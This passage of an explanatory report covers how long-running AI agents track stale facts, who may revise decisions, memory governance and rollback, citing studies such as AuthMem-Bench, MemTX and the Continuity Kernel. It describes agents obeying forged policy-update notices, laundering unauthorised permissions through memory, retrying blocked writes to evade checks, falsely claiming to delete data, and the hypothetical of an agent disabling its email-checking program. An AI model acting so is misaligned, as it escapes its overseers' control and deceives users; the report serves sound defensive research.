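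Wang and colleagues tested the system on 100 cases with three questions each. It made 3 errors (99% accuracy), while the best alternative made 29 (90%). Most of this advantage came from a separate step that checks whether a question assumes an outdated fact, and accuracy fell to 83% without it. When the system didn't follow the links, errors rose only from 3 to 11, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057).

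This is weak evidence against dependency tracking, because each case had only six earlier memories and the agent nearly always saw the new evidence anyway. In a ten-week job with thousands of records, the agent might see the old delivery date without the email that undermined it. The study is also weak evidence for dependency tracking, because the researchers supplied the links, which a real agent would have to record or infer from text. And in every case, everything along the chain was affected, so the test couldn't show whether the system would withdraw too much.

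The result on preserving history is clearer. A system that overwrote its memories answered only 42% of questions about the past correctly, while PACMI answered all of them correctly. The record of supplier A's March quote is worth keeping for the same reason, since the finance director may later ask why the forecast was £12,000 too low.

### Which method to use

The methods detect different kinds of change, so an agent on a long job needs more than one of them.

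| Method | Works when | Fails when |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | The source gives a time limit | No one knows the limit, or the fact changes sooner |
| Latest-value rule | The new value reaches the agent with a correct date | No new value has arrived, an old report arrives late, or the newer record concerns something else |
| Dependency tracking | The agent recorded what each decision relied on | A link is missing, or the agent doesn't notice the first change |
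| Checking again | The agent can reach a reliable source | The source is itself out of date, or the fact changes after the check |

On 20 April, a latest-value rule still gives £40,000, because no later price has arrived. The expiry date shows that the agent has no valid price. Dependency tracking then identifies the forecast, the choice of supplier and the delivery date as needing review. But the agent can find out what supplier A charges now only by making a new enquiry. None of these methods detects when a later value comes from someone who has no right to set it.

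Changes that nobody reports to the agent are the hardest to detect. Suppose the landlord delays the handover of the new office and tells only the finance department. The agent has no expiry date for the handover, no newer value, and no reason to follow any links, so it has to check whether the handover date still holds.

An agent can't verify every assumption before every action. With 200 recorded assumptions and 30 actions a day, that would take 6,000 checks a day, many of which would involve messaging people who have other work to do. Dependency records reduce the number by showing which assumptions each action relies on, so the agent needs to check only those before it acts.

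The agent can then weigh the effort of a check against the expected loss from being wrong. Suppose handover dates change at random about once every 100 days. The chance that one has changed after *t* days is 1 − e^(−*t*/100), or about 33% after 40 days. If booking lorries for the wrong day would cost £3,000, the expected loss is about £990, which easily justifies an email to the landlord. It would not be worth checking the number of coat hooks every day. The rates are guesses, but the agent can improve them as it learns how often things change.

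Finding that one assumption has lapsed can also be a reason to check others. *RegimeCouncil* (2026) points out that facts sometimes change separately and sometimes in clusters, and proposes a system that decides which is happening as new evidence comes in. For example, an agent that learns supplier A has raised its price because fuel costs more should expect supplier B's price to have changed too, but a new phone number for supplier A is no reason to expect a change at supplier B.

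The agent must also identify an assumption before it can check it. The plan for the office move may depend on the new building allowing weekend deliveries, even though nobody has mentioned this. Before placing the order, the agent could ask a model to list everything that must be true for the plan to work, then confirm those that would cause serious problems if false. The model would probably list delivery hours, but it would be less likely to list a street festival that closes the road on 1 June.

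## Who may revise an earlier decision?

A later message revises an earlier decision only if its sender had the authority to change that decision. Supplier A sets its own prices, so its newest figure, the £52,000 it asked for in May, replaces the expired quote of £40,000. The finance director sets the spending cap. The colleague's message of 12 May is newer than the director's, but the cap is £60,000 only if the director raised it or the colleague had the authority to raise it.

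### Rules about changing rules

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished primary rules, which impose duties, from secondary rules, which are about the primary rules. Secondary rules include "rules of change", which give particular people the power to make, amend or repeal rules. In the office move, "spend no more than £45,000" is a primary rule, and "the finance director sets the budget" is a rule of change. The agent's records may include the exact wording of the cap but not who can change it, because everyone in the office already knows.

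Hart also pointed out that breaking a rule differs from failing to exercise a power. A thief has done something wrong, but someone who signs a will without witnesses has only failed to make a valid will. Similarly, if colleagues have no power over the budget, the cap stays at £45,000 even if the colleague's message was honest, and the agent doesn't have to accuse anyone.

Rules of change explain how a decision can outlast the person who made it. Hart gives the example of a woman prosecuted in England in 1944 under the Witchcraft Act of 1735. Everyone who passed the Act was long dead, but it was still in force because the power to make law belongs to Parliament as an institution, and no later Parliament had repealed the Act.

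The comparison with law is limited because Parliament changes a law through a public procedure that leaves a record, while office decisions can change informally. A finance director, for example, can raise a cap in a brief conversation that nobody writes down. An agent in an office therefore often has to find out both who can change a decision and whether that person has done so.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic rank instructions

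OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. It gives each instruction a level of authority, and an instruction at a higher level overrides one at a lower level:

| Level | Where the instruction comes from |
|---|---|
| Root | Fixed rules in the *Model Spec*, which no message can override |
| System | OpenAI's other rules, including its system messages |
| Developer | Whoever builds an application on the model |
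| User | Whoever uses the application |
| Guideline | OpenAI's defaults, which users and developers can override even by implication |
| No authority | Tool results, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages |

A later message overrides an earlier one only if both are at the same level, so a user can't cancel a developer's rule by sending a later message. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the document. It published a new version in August 2026, but the summary of changes in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) doesn't mention the ranking.

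The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 recognises three kinds of principal: Anthropic, operators (the businesses that build on Claude) and users. Claude should generally trust them in that order. The order isn't strict, since users have some protections that operators can't remove, and the document leaves more to the model's judgement than OpenAI's does. The two companies give similar answers to the questions that matter for the office move:

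| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Does a later instruction win? | Yes, at the same level | Usually, but an earlier one can govern how to treat later ones, as when a user sets up a game |
| Can someone delegate authority? | Yes, a higher-level instruction can give authority to a document or web page, and any sub-agents must keep to the same limits | Yes, but authority can't grow as it passes down, and an approval relayed by an agent that couldn't give it is only a report |
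| Do instructions in documents and tool results count? | Not by default | As information, not as orders |

Neither ranking includes a level for a finance director. If the director and the colleague both write to the agent in its chat window, both are users, and OpenAI's rule about later messages favours the later figure, £60,000. If the agent reads both messages in a mailbox, they are tool results and have no authority by default, and this applies even to the director's original cap.

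Another OpenAI rule works better here. It requires an agent with a long task to keep to an agreed "scope of autonomy", which covers what the agent may pursue, what it may spend and when it must stop for approval. Only the original user or developer can change that scope, even if a wider one seems to be in the user's interest. OpenAI suggests recording the scope in fields such as maximum cost and permitted tools, with a time limit after which the agent stops until someone confirms a new scope. If the £45,000 cap is recorded as the maximum cost, the colleague can't raise it.

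But the "original user" is unclear if the head of operations assigned the job and the finance director set the cap. The company can settle this by putting its own rules of change in the developer's instructions, for example that the finance director controls the budget and the head of operations approves messages to suppliers. Anthropic's constitution allows for one user to have authority over a project's design and another over its resources. Authority in an office usually depends on the subject as well as on rank, so the head of operations may be as senior as the finance director and still have no say over the cap.

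Under such a rule, the agent can treat the colleague's message as a report that someone has raised the cap. It records the report as unconfirmed, keeps the cap at £45,000 and asks the finance director. Meanwhile, it can write to supplier A to ask for more time only if the head of operations approves the message.

### Four policies for a disputed change

A company could give its agent any of four simple policies for conflicting decisions:

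| Policy | Cap on 12 May | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The latest message wins | £60,000 | Anyone who can reach the agent can undo a decision, by mistake or on purpose |
| The highest rank wins | £45,000, unless the colleague outranks the director | Senior people can override decisions they know little about, and equals can't settle a conflict |
| Only the original decider or a named delegate may change it | £45,000 until one of them confirms a new figure | Work stops if neither is available |
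| Ask when unsure | £45,000 until someone answers | Delays and interruptions, and the agent has to notice that it should be unsure |

The first policy works well for messages from the same person. If the finance director writes "£45,000" in March and "£50,000" in April, the agent should use the April figure. The policy fails once several people can write to the agent.

Ranking people helps when a senior manager has authority over everything below. But if the chief executive says, "Just get the move done, whatever it takes," the agent could read this as lifting the cap, even though the chief executive may never have known about the cap.

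Keeping the decision with its original owner avoids both problems and is the best default for the cap. Allowing a delegate makes the policy more practical, provided the delegate's power is limited. Ding and colleagues describe systems in which authority can only narrow as it passes from one party to the next. If the finance director lets a deputy raise the cap by up to £5,000, the deputy can approve £50,000 but not Supplier A's £52,000, and can't give anyone else a larger allowance.

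The policy leads to deadlock if the finance director has left and never named a delegate. The cap would then stay at £45,000 indefinitely, even if everyone in the company agreed it was too low. As with the head of operations' rule about drafts, the company can avoid this by attaching the power to the post instead of the person, and it can decide in advance who holds the power while the post is vacant. It could also set a time limit, so that a question the director hasn't answered within two days goes to the chief executive.

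The system still has to ask a person about anything these rules don't cover, but OpenAI warns that people who are asked to confirm trivial actions can get used to confirming everything automatically.

While the agent waits for confirmation, acting on the old decision can be riskier than pausing. Suppose the finance director told it to pay a £5,000 deposit on 15 May, and a colleague writes on 14 May that the director has withdrawn the instruction. If the deposit isn't refundable, the agent should hold the payment and check. The colleague's word justifies delaying a payment that the agent can make a day later, though it wouldn't justify making one. Similarly, Anthropic's constitution calls for closer scrutiny of requests to relax a restriction than of requests to be more careful. Pausing can still do harm, for instance if the deposit secures the only free date in June.

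### Claims of authority in the text

These policies assume that the agent can identify who sent a message. Chen tested what happens when it can't, using five company-specific rules that the harness had pinned so that compaction couldn't remove them. The tests covered three models, with 60 trials for each condition.

When a notice in a tool's output claimed that someone had withdrawn the pinned rules, and the harness then summarised that notice, the agents broke a pinned rule in only 2% of trials. They did so in 17% of trials when a recent message that looked like a policy update from the operator claimed to replace the pinned rules, even though the rule's exact wording was still in their context.

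Chen then labelled the pinned rules to show that they came from the operator and that nothing in the conversation could override them. Violations fell to 10%, from about ten trials to six. A drop that small could easily be due to chance, so it's unclear whether the labels helped.

Chen concludes that the system has to verify authority outside the text the model reads, because a label is only more text. In the office move, the harness could accept changes to the cap only from the finance director's login, so an email claiming to come from the director would not change it.

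Verification establishes who sent a message, but the company also needs a rule of change, which sets who may revise a decision. The colleague's login would prove that the 12 May message is genuine, but the message wouldn't change the cap if the colleague had no authority over the budget.

### When memory turns a report into a permission

An agent could handle the colleague's message correctly on 12 May and still make a mistake in June if its memory has by then shortened "a colleague reports that the cap is £60,000" to "the cap is £60,000". In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) call this "authority collapse", in which the memory keeps a claim but loses the facts about its source that limit how the agent may use the claim.

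The benchmark AuthMem-Bench contains 350 pairs of conversation histories. In one history of each pair, the user makes a statement, such as that they live in Seattle. In the other, the same statement comes from a source that can't speak for the user, such as a third party's report. A later task, like updating the user's profile, is permissible only if the user made the statement.

The researchers tested seven ways of writing memories with each of seven models, and found authority collapse at least once in 48 of the 49 combinations. The remaining combination stored none of the claims that lacked authority. On average, 17.8% of these claims entered memory as if they had authority, 8.2% entered with their limits intact, and 74.0% didn't enter at all, so stored claims lost their limits about two-thirds of the time.

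Zhan and colleagues then gave models a memory directly and counted how often they took the action when it was forbidden and when it was permitted:

| What the memory contained | Forbidden action taken | Permitted action taken |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim, with its source in the text | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The claim, with a separate label for its authority | 5.8% | 53.9% |
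| The claim, with both | 2.7% | 53.9% |

The models couldn't tell the two cases apart from the claim alone. Naming the source in a sentence helped only a little, while a separate label helped a lot. In a test of the whole process, one model wrote and used the memories and another assigned the labels. Forbidden actions fell from 59 out of 350 without labels to none with them, while the number of permitted tasks completed went from 139 to 140.

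These labels seem to work better than Chen's, but the two tests differ. AuthMem-Bench included no forged user messages, and the system labelled each claim by whether it came from the user, the assistant or a tool. Labelling by these categories is also the method's main limit in an office, because the finance director and the colleague get the same label if both write to the agent as users. The company would need labels that identify the person and what that person may decide.

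*Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) studies permissions that change over time. In its tests, one model turns a company's history into a memory, and another model acts on a later request using only that memory. In one case, a buyer may spend up to $6,000 on lunches and coffee from a caterer, and an amendment then narrows the permission to lunches. Later, a purchasing record lists the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments". The record has no authority to change the permission, but the first model adds refreshments to the permission, and the second model orders $6,000 worth of refreshments.

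The way the model maintained its memory made a large difference. These are averages across tasks in procurement, cybersecurity and finance:

| How the model maintained its memory | Unauthorised requests carried out | Authorised requests carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Free text, written once from the full history | 1.3% | 97.4% |
| Free text, updated step by step | 14.9% | 90.2% |
| Structured records, written once from the full history | 0.8% | 95.9% |
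| Structured records, updated step by step | 27.7% | 94.5% |
| Structured records, rebuilt from the full history after every three steps | 4.3% | 96.0% |

An agent on a long job normally updates its memory step by step, which was the least safe of the methods tested. When the memory contained a false permission, the acting model acted on it in 99.0% of trials. After the researchers corrected the memory, the model carried out the unauthorised request in only 1 of 390 trials.

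Repetition alone caused many of the errors. In one set of histories, the false-permission rate was 0.5% when a superseded permission was never mentioned again and 17.5% when it was restated twice. If the finance director lowered the cap in the office move, colleagues who kept quoting the old figure could restore it in the agent's memory.

Cerruti and colleagues tried several remedies, and most had a serious drawback:

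- **Keeping only records whose every source had authority** cut unauthorised actions from 23.5% to 7.3%, but authorised ones fell from 93.1% to 53.2%. The filter deleted valid permissions if the record also cited a colleague.
- **Telling the model to record only permissions from an authorised approver** cut unauthorised actions from 45.9% to 11.8% in finance. In cybersecurity they rose from 10.5% to 20.4%, because the model more often failed to save a genuine change.
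- **Rebuilding the memory from the full history** worked best overall, though it required up to three times as much input. It also has to happen at the right time. In a small procurement test, two ordinary updates after a rebuild were enough to bring unauthorised actions to 48.1%.

The cases were invented, and none of the seven models that wrote the memories came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so the rates may not apply to the leading agents. But the results are a good reason to check any stored permission against the finance director's original message before a large payment.

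### Memory that several agents share

If the office move involves several agents with a common memory, a mistaken entry by one of them misleads all the others. Cuadros, Maiga and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that rules about who can read and write the memory leave a question open: who decides that one agent's note becomes something every agent relies on? They compare four answers:

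| Who decides | Advantage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, so every plausible note stays | Little effort | False notes persist |
| Software that applies principles written by people | Works at scale | It misses whatever the principles leave out |
| Automatic tests or scores | Selects for measurable performance | Notes that score well can still be unsound |
| A person or committee that approves each note | Allows for judgement | Delays and the reviewer's own bias |

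Cuadros and colleagues propose separate stores for each agent's private notes, for shared lessons and decisions, for archived material, and for the state of current projects, because different kinds of memory need different treatment. Only the shared store requires evidence and formal approval for every entry. A correction there supersedes the old entry without erasing it, so people can still see what was wrong and who approved the change.

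The spending cap doesn't fit this scheme well. It applies to one project and ends with it, so the scheme would put it among the lightly governed project notes, but a wrong figure could cost the company thousands of pounds. It would be better to base the approval an entry needs on the harm it could cause if it were false.

The evidence for the proposal comes from a single system. Before the system had these rules, an automatic memory file kept three plausible but false entries until someone audited it. With the rules in place, an agent still fabricated something, and the operator added a rule about when agents should abstain. Cuadros and colleagues say this shows how such a system can work, not that it works better than others.

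Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, also want to separate the process that rewrites memory from the process that approves the changes. Their proposal, which they haven't tested, checks new entries for consistency before storing them. It also lets old entries fade. The weight of an entry is

w = exp(−(*t*/η)^κ)

where *t* is the time since the system last retrieved it, η sets how quickly entries fade and κ sets the shape of the curve. The system deletes or archives an entry when its weight falls below a threshold.

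This is reasonable for observations but dangerous for commitments. If η is 30 days, κ is 1, and the agent last retrieved the head of operations' instruction on 3 March, the instruction's weight would be about 0.1 by 12 May. A system with a threshold of 0.2 would have removed it three weeks earlier, even though nobody with the authority to end it had decided to.

A reviewer could approve each change instead. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for memory operations, lets a system send a reviewer the exact difference between the old memory and the new one before it stores, deletes or merges anything. The reviewer's reply includes their identity. An optional feature learns which changes the reviewer always accepts and approves similar ones automatically. This saves time on routine notes, but the company should exclude spending limits, since ten harmless changes to a budget note don't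 show that the eleventh is harmless.

Qi, Xu and Li (2026), in *When Not to Write Memory*, deal with a mistake that is easy to make when several agents agree. Suppose three agents each record a cap of £60,000. This looks like three confirmations, but all three may have read the same message from the same colleague. Their system, GovMem, handles a proposed memory in four steps:

1. It groups similar observations and keeps a record of where each came from.
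2. It estimates how much independent support they provide, so that observations with a common source, prompt or tool don't count as separate votes.
3. It looks for evidence against the claim and checks where the claim applies.
4. It promotes the claim to long-term memory, rejects it, or refers it to a person.

The main measure is false promotion, the share of promoted claims that shouldn't have been promoted. In synthetic tests, this was 59.7% for a policy that promoted any claim that recurred and 4.0% for GovMem. GovMem still promoted 96% of the valid claims, and it referred 15% of all claims to a person.

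The results were less impressive on 120 claims from the researchers' own projects, which people had labelled by hand:

| Policy | Promoted | Wrongly promoted | Referred to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote whatever recurs | 120 | 53 | 0 |
| Check source and scope | 105 | 39 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 decides | 72 | 7 | 45 |
| Refer every claim without independent evidence | 61 | 2 | 59 |
| GovMem | 31 | 1 | 83 |

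GovMem made only one mistake, but people had to review more than two-thirds of the claims. A simple policy of referring to reviewers every claim that lacked independent evidence had about the same error rate and promoted twice as many claims, so it looks like the better choice for most companies. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that GovMem doesn't outperform this policy.

Two reviewers also judged 133 high-impact claims from public records of coding agents. None was safe to promote automatically, including 11 that had passed an automatic verification check. Many were file listings, standard test output or notes about one debugging session. The reviewers gave the same verdict on only 78 claims. Most of their disagreements were about whether to reject a claim or refer it, and they never both wanted to promote the same claim.

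Independent evidence also can't replace authority. Suppose the current cap is £45,000. If three colleagues each heard the finance director announce a cap of £60,000, their reports are good evidence that the director raised it, but the cap doesn't change just because the three agree that £60,000 would be sensible.

### Decisions the agent made itself

Over ten weeks an agent makes many decisions of its own, and it has to be able to change most of them. If the company let the agent choose a removal firm, the agent can switch from firm A to firm B when firm A raises its price. It has less freedom once it has made firm A a promise, because normally only firm A can release it from that promise.

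An agent should take more care when revising its interpretation of someone else's instruction. Suppose it concluded in March that the head of operations' rule covered letters to suppliers but not orders. If it later has doubts, it can decide on its own to ask her about orders too. But if it had concluded that the rule covered orders, it shouldn't drop that interpretation without asking her just because an order is urgent. Otherwise it could remove a restriction by reinterpreting it.

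Reinterpreting an instruction is more serious when it affects the controls on the agent itself. Suppose the head of operations tells the agent to finish comparing quotes by Friday, and a program that checks its outgoing emails is slowing it down. The agent might take her deadline as permission to switch the program off. But an instruction to do a job doesn't normally include permission to change the agent's controls. The company can state this in the agent's scope and name who can change them.

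An agent can also mistake its own past actions for permission. After each request, Cerruti and colleagues added a line to the history recording the agent's decision, and had the memory-writing model update its memory from that line. Over three rounds, the models created 171 permission records that cited only the agent's own log, compared with 4 when the added lines had no content. Unauthorised actions rose by less than three percentage points. The effect on authorised requests was larger, with the share that the agent carried out ending 14.3 percentage points below the comparison group.

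In the office move, the log might show that the agent placed three small orders in April without the head of operations' approval, and that nobody complained. In a human office, a manager who sees this happen for weeks and never objects may have accepted the practice. The head of operations may have accepted it too, or she may not have noticed the orders. The log doesn't show which, so the agent has to ask her before treating them as a precedent.

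## How can changes to an agent's records be controlled, audited and reversed?

A company can control changes to an agent's records by letting the model propose changes and having a separate, deterministic program decide whether they take effect. The program always reaches the same decision from the same records and evidence. For example, the model can read a long email and work out that someone wants a higher spending cap, which ordinary code does badly. The program can then check whether the finance director signed the request, however persuasive the email is. If the program also keeps earlier versions of the records, someone can later see what changed and restore an old value.

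### The Continuity Kernel

*Beyond Memory* (He and Yu, 2026) develops this pattern in a design called the Continuity Kernel. Its premise is that an agent shouldn't act on a record just because the system has stored it, since storage may contain drafts, failed attempts and suspicious entries as well as the current spending cap. The kernel therefore keeps a "head", which identifies the one accepted version of the records. Each head has a sequence number, a digital fingerprint of the accepted records and a link to the previous head. The paper defines continuity as an unbroken, authorised chain of these heads.

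Models, tools and people can't change the accepted records directly. They submit a signed proposal with six parts:

proposal = ⟨identifier, target, expected head, changes, permission changes, required evidence⟩

The expected head is the exact version the proposal would replace. The system first gathers the required evidence, which could take days if, for instance, the finance director has to confirm a figure. The kernel then runs 17 checks in a fixed order during a short transaction, which either takes effect completely or not at all. No model call, network request or human decision happens inside the transaction, so a slow reply can't hold up other changes.

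One check concerns permission. If Γ stands for the rules in force and W for the evidence, the kernel works in this order:

1. It checks whether Γ permits the proposal, given W.
2. It calculates the new rules, Γ′, by applying the permission changes to Γ.

Suppose a colleague submits a proposal that raises the cap to £60,000 and gives them control of the budget. The proposal fails because, under the old rules, the colleague can't change the cap or who controls the budget. If step 2 came first, the new rules would permit the new cap.

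Every proposal that passes the initial identity checks has one of four outcomes:

| Outcome | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Commit | The kernel installs the new version | The finance director signed a cap of £50,000 |
| Reject | The proposal fails a check, and the accepted records stay as they were | The colleague asks for £60,000 without the director's approval |
| Quarantine | The kernel stores the proposed version apart from the accepted records | The director signed "£600,000", and company policy isolates any increase of more than half |
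| Defer | Required evidence is unavailable | The colleague says the director agreed, but nobody can reach the director to confirm |

All four outcomes are final for that identifier, so retrying requires a new proposal. If an agent loses its connection and sends the same proposal twice, it gets the original outcome back, and the change happens only once.

### Two agents change the cap at once

Suppose the finance director signs a message on Monday raising the cap to £60,000 and another on Tuesday setting it at £50,000. One agent has seen only Monday's message and another only Tuesday's. Both read head 41, where the cap is £45,000, and submit proposals at almost the same moment.

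1. The proposal for £50,000 arrives first. Head 41 is still current and the director may change the budget, so the kernel commits it. The new head is 42.
2. The proposal for £60,000 arrives next. It gives 41 as the expected head, so the kernel rejects it.
3. The agent that proposed £60,000 reads head 42, sees that the director has since chosen £50,000, and drops its proposal.

Without the check in step 2, Monday's instruction would have overwritten Tuesday's. But step 3 depends on the agent. If the agent resubmits £60,000 with 42 as the expected head, the head is no longer outdated and the director did sign the message, so the kernel would commit the change unless the company's policy also compared the dates of the two instructions.

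Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) observed this in *MemTX* when they tested a similar system for memory that several agents share. The system correctly blocked outdated writes, but agents then retried them in a new transaction that already included the newer record, so the writes no longer counted as late. In these cases, the protection failed completely with three of the five models tested.

The kernel's check can also reject a good proposal. A head covers every record in its branch, which is a set of records that the kernel versions together. If a third agent has just corrected the number of desks, the kernel will therefore reject a new cap based on the previous head. A company could reduce these conflicts by giving the budget its own branch.

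Two agents could also write at once when one takes over from another. The kernel prevents this by revoking the old agent's write access before granting it to the new one. If the system crashes between the two steps, neither agent can write until someone completes the handover.

### How much testing these designs have had

He and Yu checked their rules by running a small computer model of the kernel through every sequence of up to seven steps that its settings allowed, starting from a single state. These sequences included races between writers, missing evidence and attempts at self-authorisation. The check reached 2,808,230 different states and found no violations.

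This is good evidence against simple design errors, since a race between two agents takes only a few steps. But the model had one branch, three writers and 13 proposal identifiers, while an agent on a ten-week job would make thousands of changes. The search would have missed any error that needs eight steps to appear. The last step produced about five times as many new states as the one before, so exhaustive search soon becomes impractical. The model also assumes that the database saves each change correctly, but real databases can crash halfway through saving one.

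He and Yu report no trial with working agents. Their figure of 32 microseconds per step comes from the same model and leaves out the database, the network and the time to gather evidence, so it gives little indication of how fast a real system would be.

A record that passes every check can still be false. If the landlord mistakenly confirms that the new office will be ready on 1 June, the kernel can store that date with a valid signature and a complete history. The kernel also has no control over the text in a model's context or over other software. An agent could read the £50,000 cap and still place an order for £52,000, unless the purchasing system enforces the cap.

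*MemTxn* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2026) adds a check on content, testing whether the source of an update supports it. In one test, the program accepted all 60 supported updates and rejected all 179 unsupported ones. The check would catch an agent that records an email's figure of £50,000 as £60,000, but not a mistake in the email itself.

MemTX has had more testing with language models. New records start as tentative, and the system commits them only after checking their evidence, dates, permissions and conflicts with other records. Until then, it blocks actions that can't be undone, such as a refund. Li and colleagues wrote 90 test cases, 60 with a trap and 30 ordinary tasks. With four of the five models, MemTX completed 11 to 13 percentage points more of the cases than the best alternative. With GPT-5.5, the strongest model, MemTX scored 75.6% and the best alternative 77.8%, a statistical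 tie.

In a separate set of 24 refund tasks, MemTX never issued a refund based on a wrong value with any model. With GPT-5.5, the system that had tied with MemTX made that mistake in a quarter of the tasks. The researchers designed the tests around failures that MemTX is meant to prevent, so its advantage in ordinary work may be smaller.

Every system failed on one group of cases, whichever model it used. In these cases, an agent copied private information into a shared summary without recording where it came from, then acted on the summary, so the program had no link back to the private record. A deterministic check is therefore only as reliable as the information the agent gives it, unless the harness records the sources itself.

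### Six questions about every stored item

The kernel decides which version of a record counts, but a company also has to decide what each record should contain. Ding and colleagues propose six questions in their survey of agents with persistent state:

| Property | Question | Answer for the spending cap |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | What permits this item to influence an action? | The finance director's decision |
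| Scope | Which people, tasks and times does it cover? | The office move, until it is complete |
| Mutability | Can it change, fade or be replaced? | The director can replace it, and it shouldn't fade |
| Provenance | Where did it come from, and how has it changed? | The director's message in March |
| Recoverability | Can the company undo what followed from it? | Only if the agent recorded which orders relied on it |
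| Actionability | Is it evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment to act? | A policy |

These answers can change over the life of a record, which the survey divides into ten stages: observe, write, validate, organise, retrieve, act, update, forget, audit and roll back. A cap might enter memory with the right scope, for example, and lose it when a model organises several notes into one. Ding and colleagues therefore give five invariants, or rules that should hold at every stage:

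- **Authority monotonicity:** an item can influence an action only under a permission that is still valid, and no permission widens silently.
- **Scope non-expansion:** no step silently extends an item to new people or tasks.
- **Deletion propagation:** deleting an item also removes it from summaries, search indexes and copies.
- **Provenance preservation:** a summary keeps enough information about its sources for someone to check and correct it.
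- **Rollback traceability:** every action has a link to the records that justified it.

The survey covers 435 works, and a work can count towards several stages. Retrieval comes up in 269 and writing in 200, compared with 88 for auditing, 66 for forgetting and 27 for rollback. Many of the searches looked specifically for the less-studied topics, so a lack of searching doesn't explain their lower counts. The share of works that deal with forgetting, auditing or rollback also rose from 12% in 2023 to 46% in 2026. The counts measure how much attention each stage gets, so they don't prove that rollback deserves as many papers as retrieval. It is more worrying that none of the 435 works reported how often a system recovered from corrupted records, or what resources the recovery took.

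### A test of governance

Ding and colleagues also designed a test, the Always-On Evaluation Protocol, that scores how a system handles its records instead of how well it answers questions. The system receives a series of events, such as a restart, a withdrawn permission or a request to delete something. A program then separately counts the obligations the system has met, such as recording a deletion or reporting a conflict, and the leaks it has avoided, such as revealing a deleted address. The separation matters because a system with no memory never leaks anything.

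In a pilot with nine event patterns, most systems used the small model Qwen2.5-7B:

| System | Obligations met (of 15) | Leak checks passed (of 41) |
|---|---|---|
| Program that follows the protocol's rules | 15 | 41 |
| No memory | 0 | 41 |
| Full text in context, text by recency, or similarity search | 7 each | 40 each |
| Extracted facts, in the style of Mem0 | 4 | 38 |
| Mem0 itself | 3 | 36 |

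The perfect score shows only that a system can meet all the obligations, because the researchers wrote that program to follow them. The identical scores in the third row are more informative, because those three systems found text in different ways but failed the same obligations, such as reporting which permissions were current. Ding and colleagues attribute these failures to the lack of any field for that information. They haven't yet tested whether adding such fields to Mem0 would close the gap, and larger models might infer more from the text alone.

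### What is hard to reverse

Restoring the accepted records is comparatively easy. Suppose an agent garbles the list of suppliers in May and the company wants April's version back. The Continuity Kernel doesn't return to the old head, which would wipe out everything since. It creates a new one:

new records = April's values for the chosen items, current values for the rest

new permissions = current permissions

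If the company ended a deputy's power to approve spending in late April, the restored list doesn't give that power back. The company still has to choose the items carefully, because including the spending cap would restore April's figure.

Correcting an agent's records doesn't undo the emails it has sent or the orders it has placed. If the agent placed an order under a false cap, the company can only take a compensating step, such as asking the supplier to cancel and paying a fee. Rollback can add to the damage. Ding and colleagues describe agents that restart from a saved point and write a request slightly differently the second time, so the receiving system treats it as new and pays twice. The kernel gives each outside action an identifier and accepts each identifier only once, though He and Yu acknowledge that faulty software at the point of sending could still repeat the action.

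**Summaries and conclusions.** Deleting a false record doesn't remove the conclusions the agent drew from it. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that, once someone has identified the false record, follows recorded links to find the conclusions, actions and new memories that came from it. The system keeps those with independent support, disables others that still contain details from the false record, and repeats only the steps needed to correct the answer.

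In 150 test cases, the system corrected the answer 85.3% of the time, compared with 77.3% when a language model judged what to repair. The system also kept every sound memory and made 41.8% fewer model calls. But when agents used the repaired memory again, the original failure came back in 26.6% of cases, compared with 12.1% for the language-model method, which redid more of the work. If the memory sets a spending cap, the more thorough repair would be worth the extra calls.

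The check for independent support is also lenient. The system keeps a plan that depends on both a date and a budget even if it has just one reliable source, for the date. In the office move, it could keep an order with the right delivery date but a price based on the false cap.

MemTX can disable copies that other agents hold in shared memory if the system recorded where the copies came from. It can't reach a copy in supplier A's own system, so the agent has to send supplier A a correction and ask for confirmation. Agents within the company can avoid the problem by looking up the cap in the accepted records each time they need it instead of keeping copies.

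### Audit trails and the right to deletion

An auditor has to be able to reconstruct who made a change, on what evidence and under which rules. The kernel issues a signed receipt for each outcome, but the signature doesn't prove that the change took effect, because the kernel may sign just before the database fails to save. To confirm that it did take effect, the auditor has to find the receipt in the saved history. Checking that the decision was right also requires the original evidence, so the company has to keep it.

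That evidence may contain personal data. *FSFM* (2026) points out that keeping everything conflicts with the "right to be forgotten" in the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and with the principle of storing only the data a purpose requires. Suppose an employee tells the agent about a medical condition to explain why she needs a ground-floor desk, and later asks it to delete the message. The seating plan depends on that message, a summary may repeat it, and full deletion is impossible if the message is also in an audit log that nobody can alter.

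An agent's claim that it has forgotten something isn't reliable. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, Ohrimenko (2026) found that current models fail to delete information on request even when they claim to have done so. Removing the messages that match the request isn't enough, because later messages may repeat or depend on them. Ordinary software can also keep deleted text. In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) found that one version of Mem0 copies the text of a deleted memory into its history table as part of the deletion.

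Ameur and colleagues propose Linera, a system that encrypts every record and deletes a record by destroying its key. The key to a summary depends on the keys to everything the model could see when it wrote the summary. If the system destroys the key to the employee's message, nobody can read the message or anything the model wrote while it could see the message, including copies in old backups. In tests with 71 planted secrets, an attacker with all the files and current keys recovered 70 after ordinary deletion, 67 when each record had an independent key, and none with Linera.

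The disadvantage is that deletion also destroys harmless records. If users delete a random share *p* of their messages, a summary written from *f* messages survives with a probability of about

(1 − *p*)^*f*

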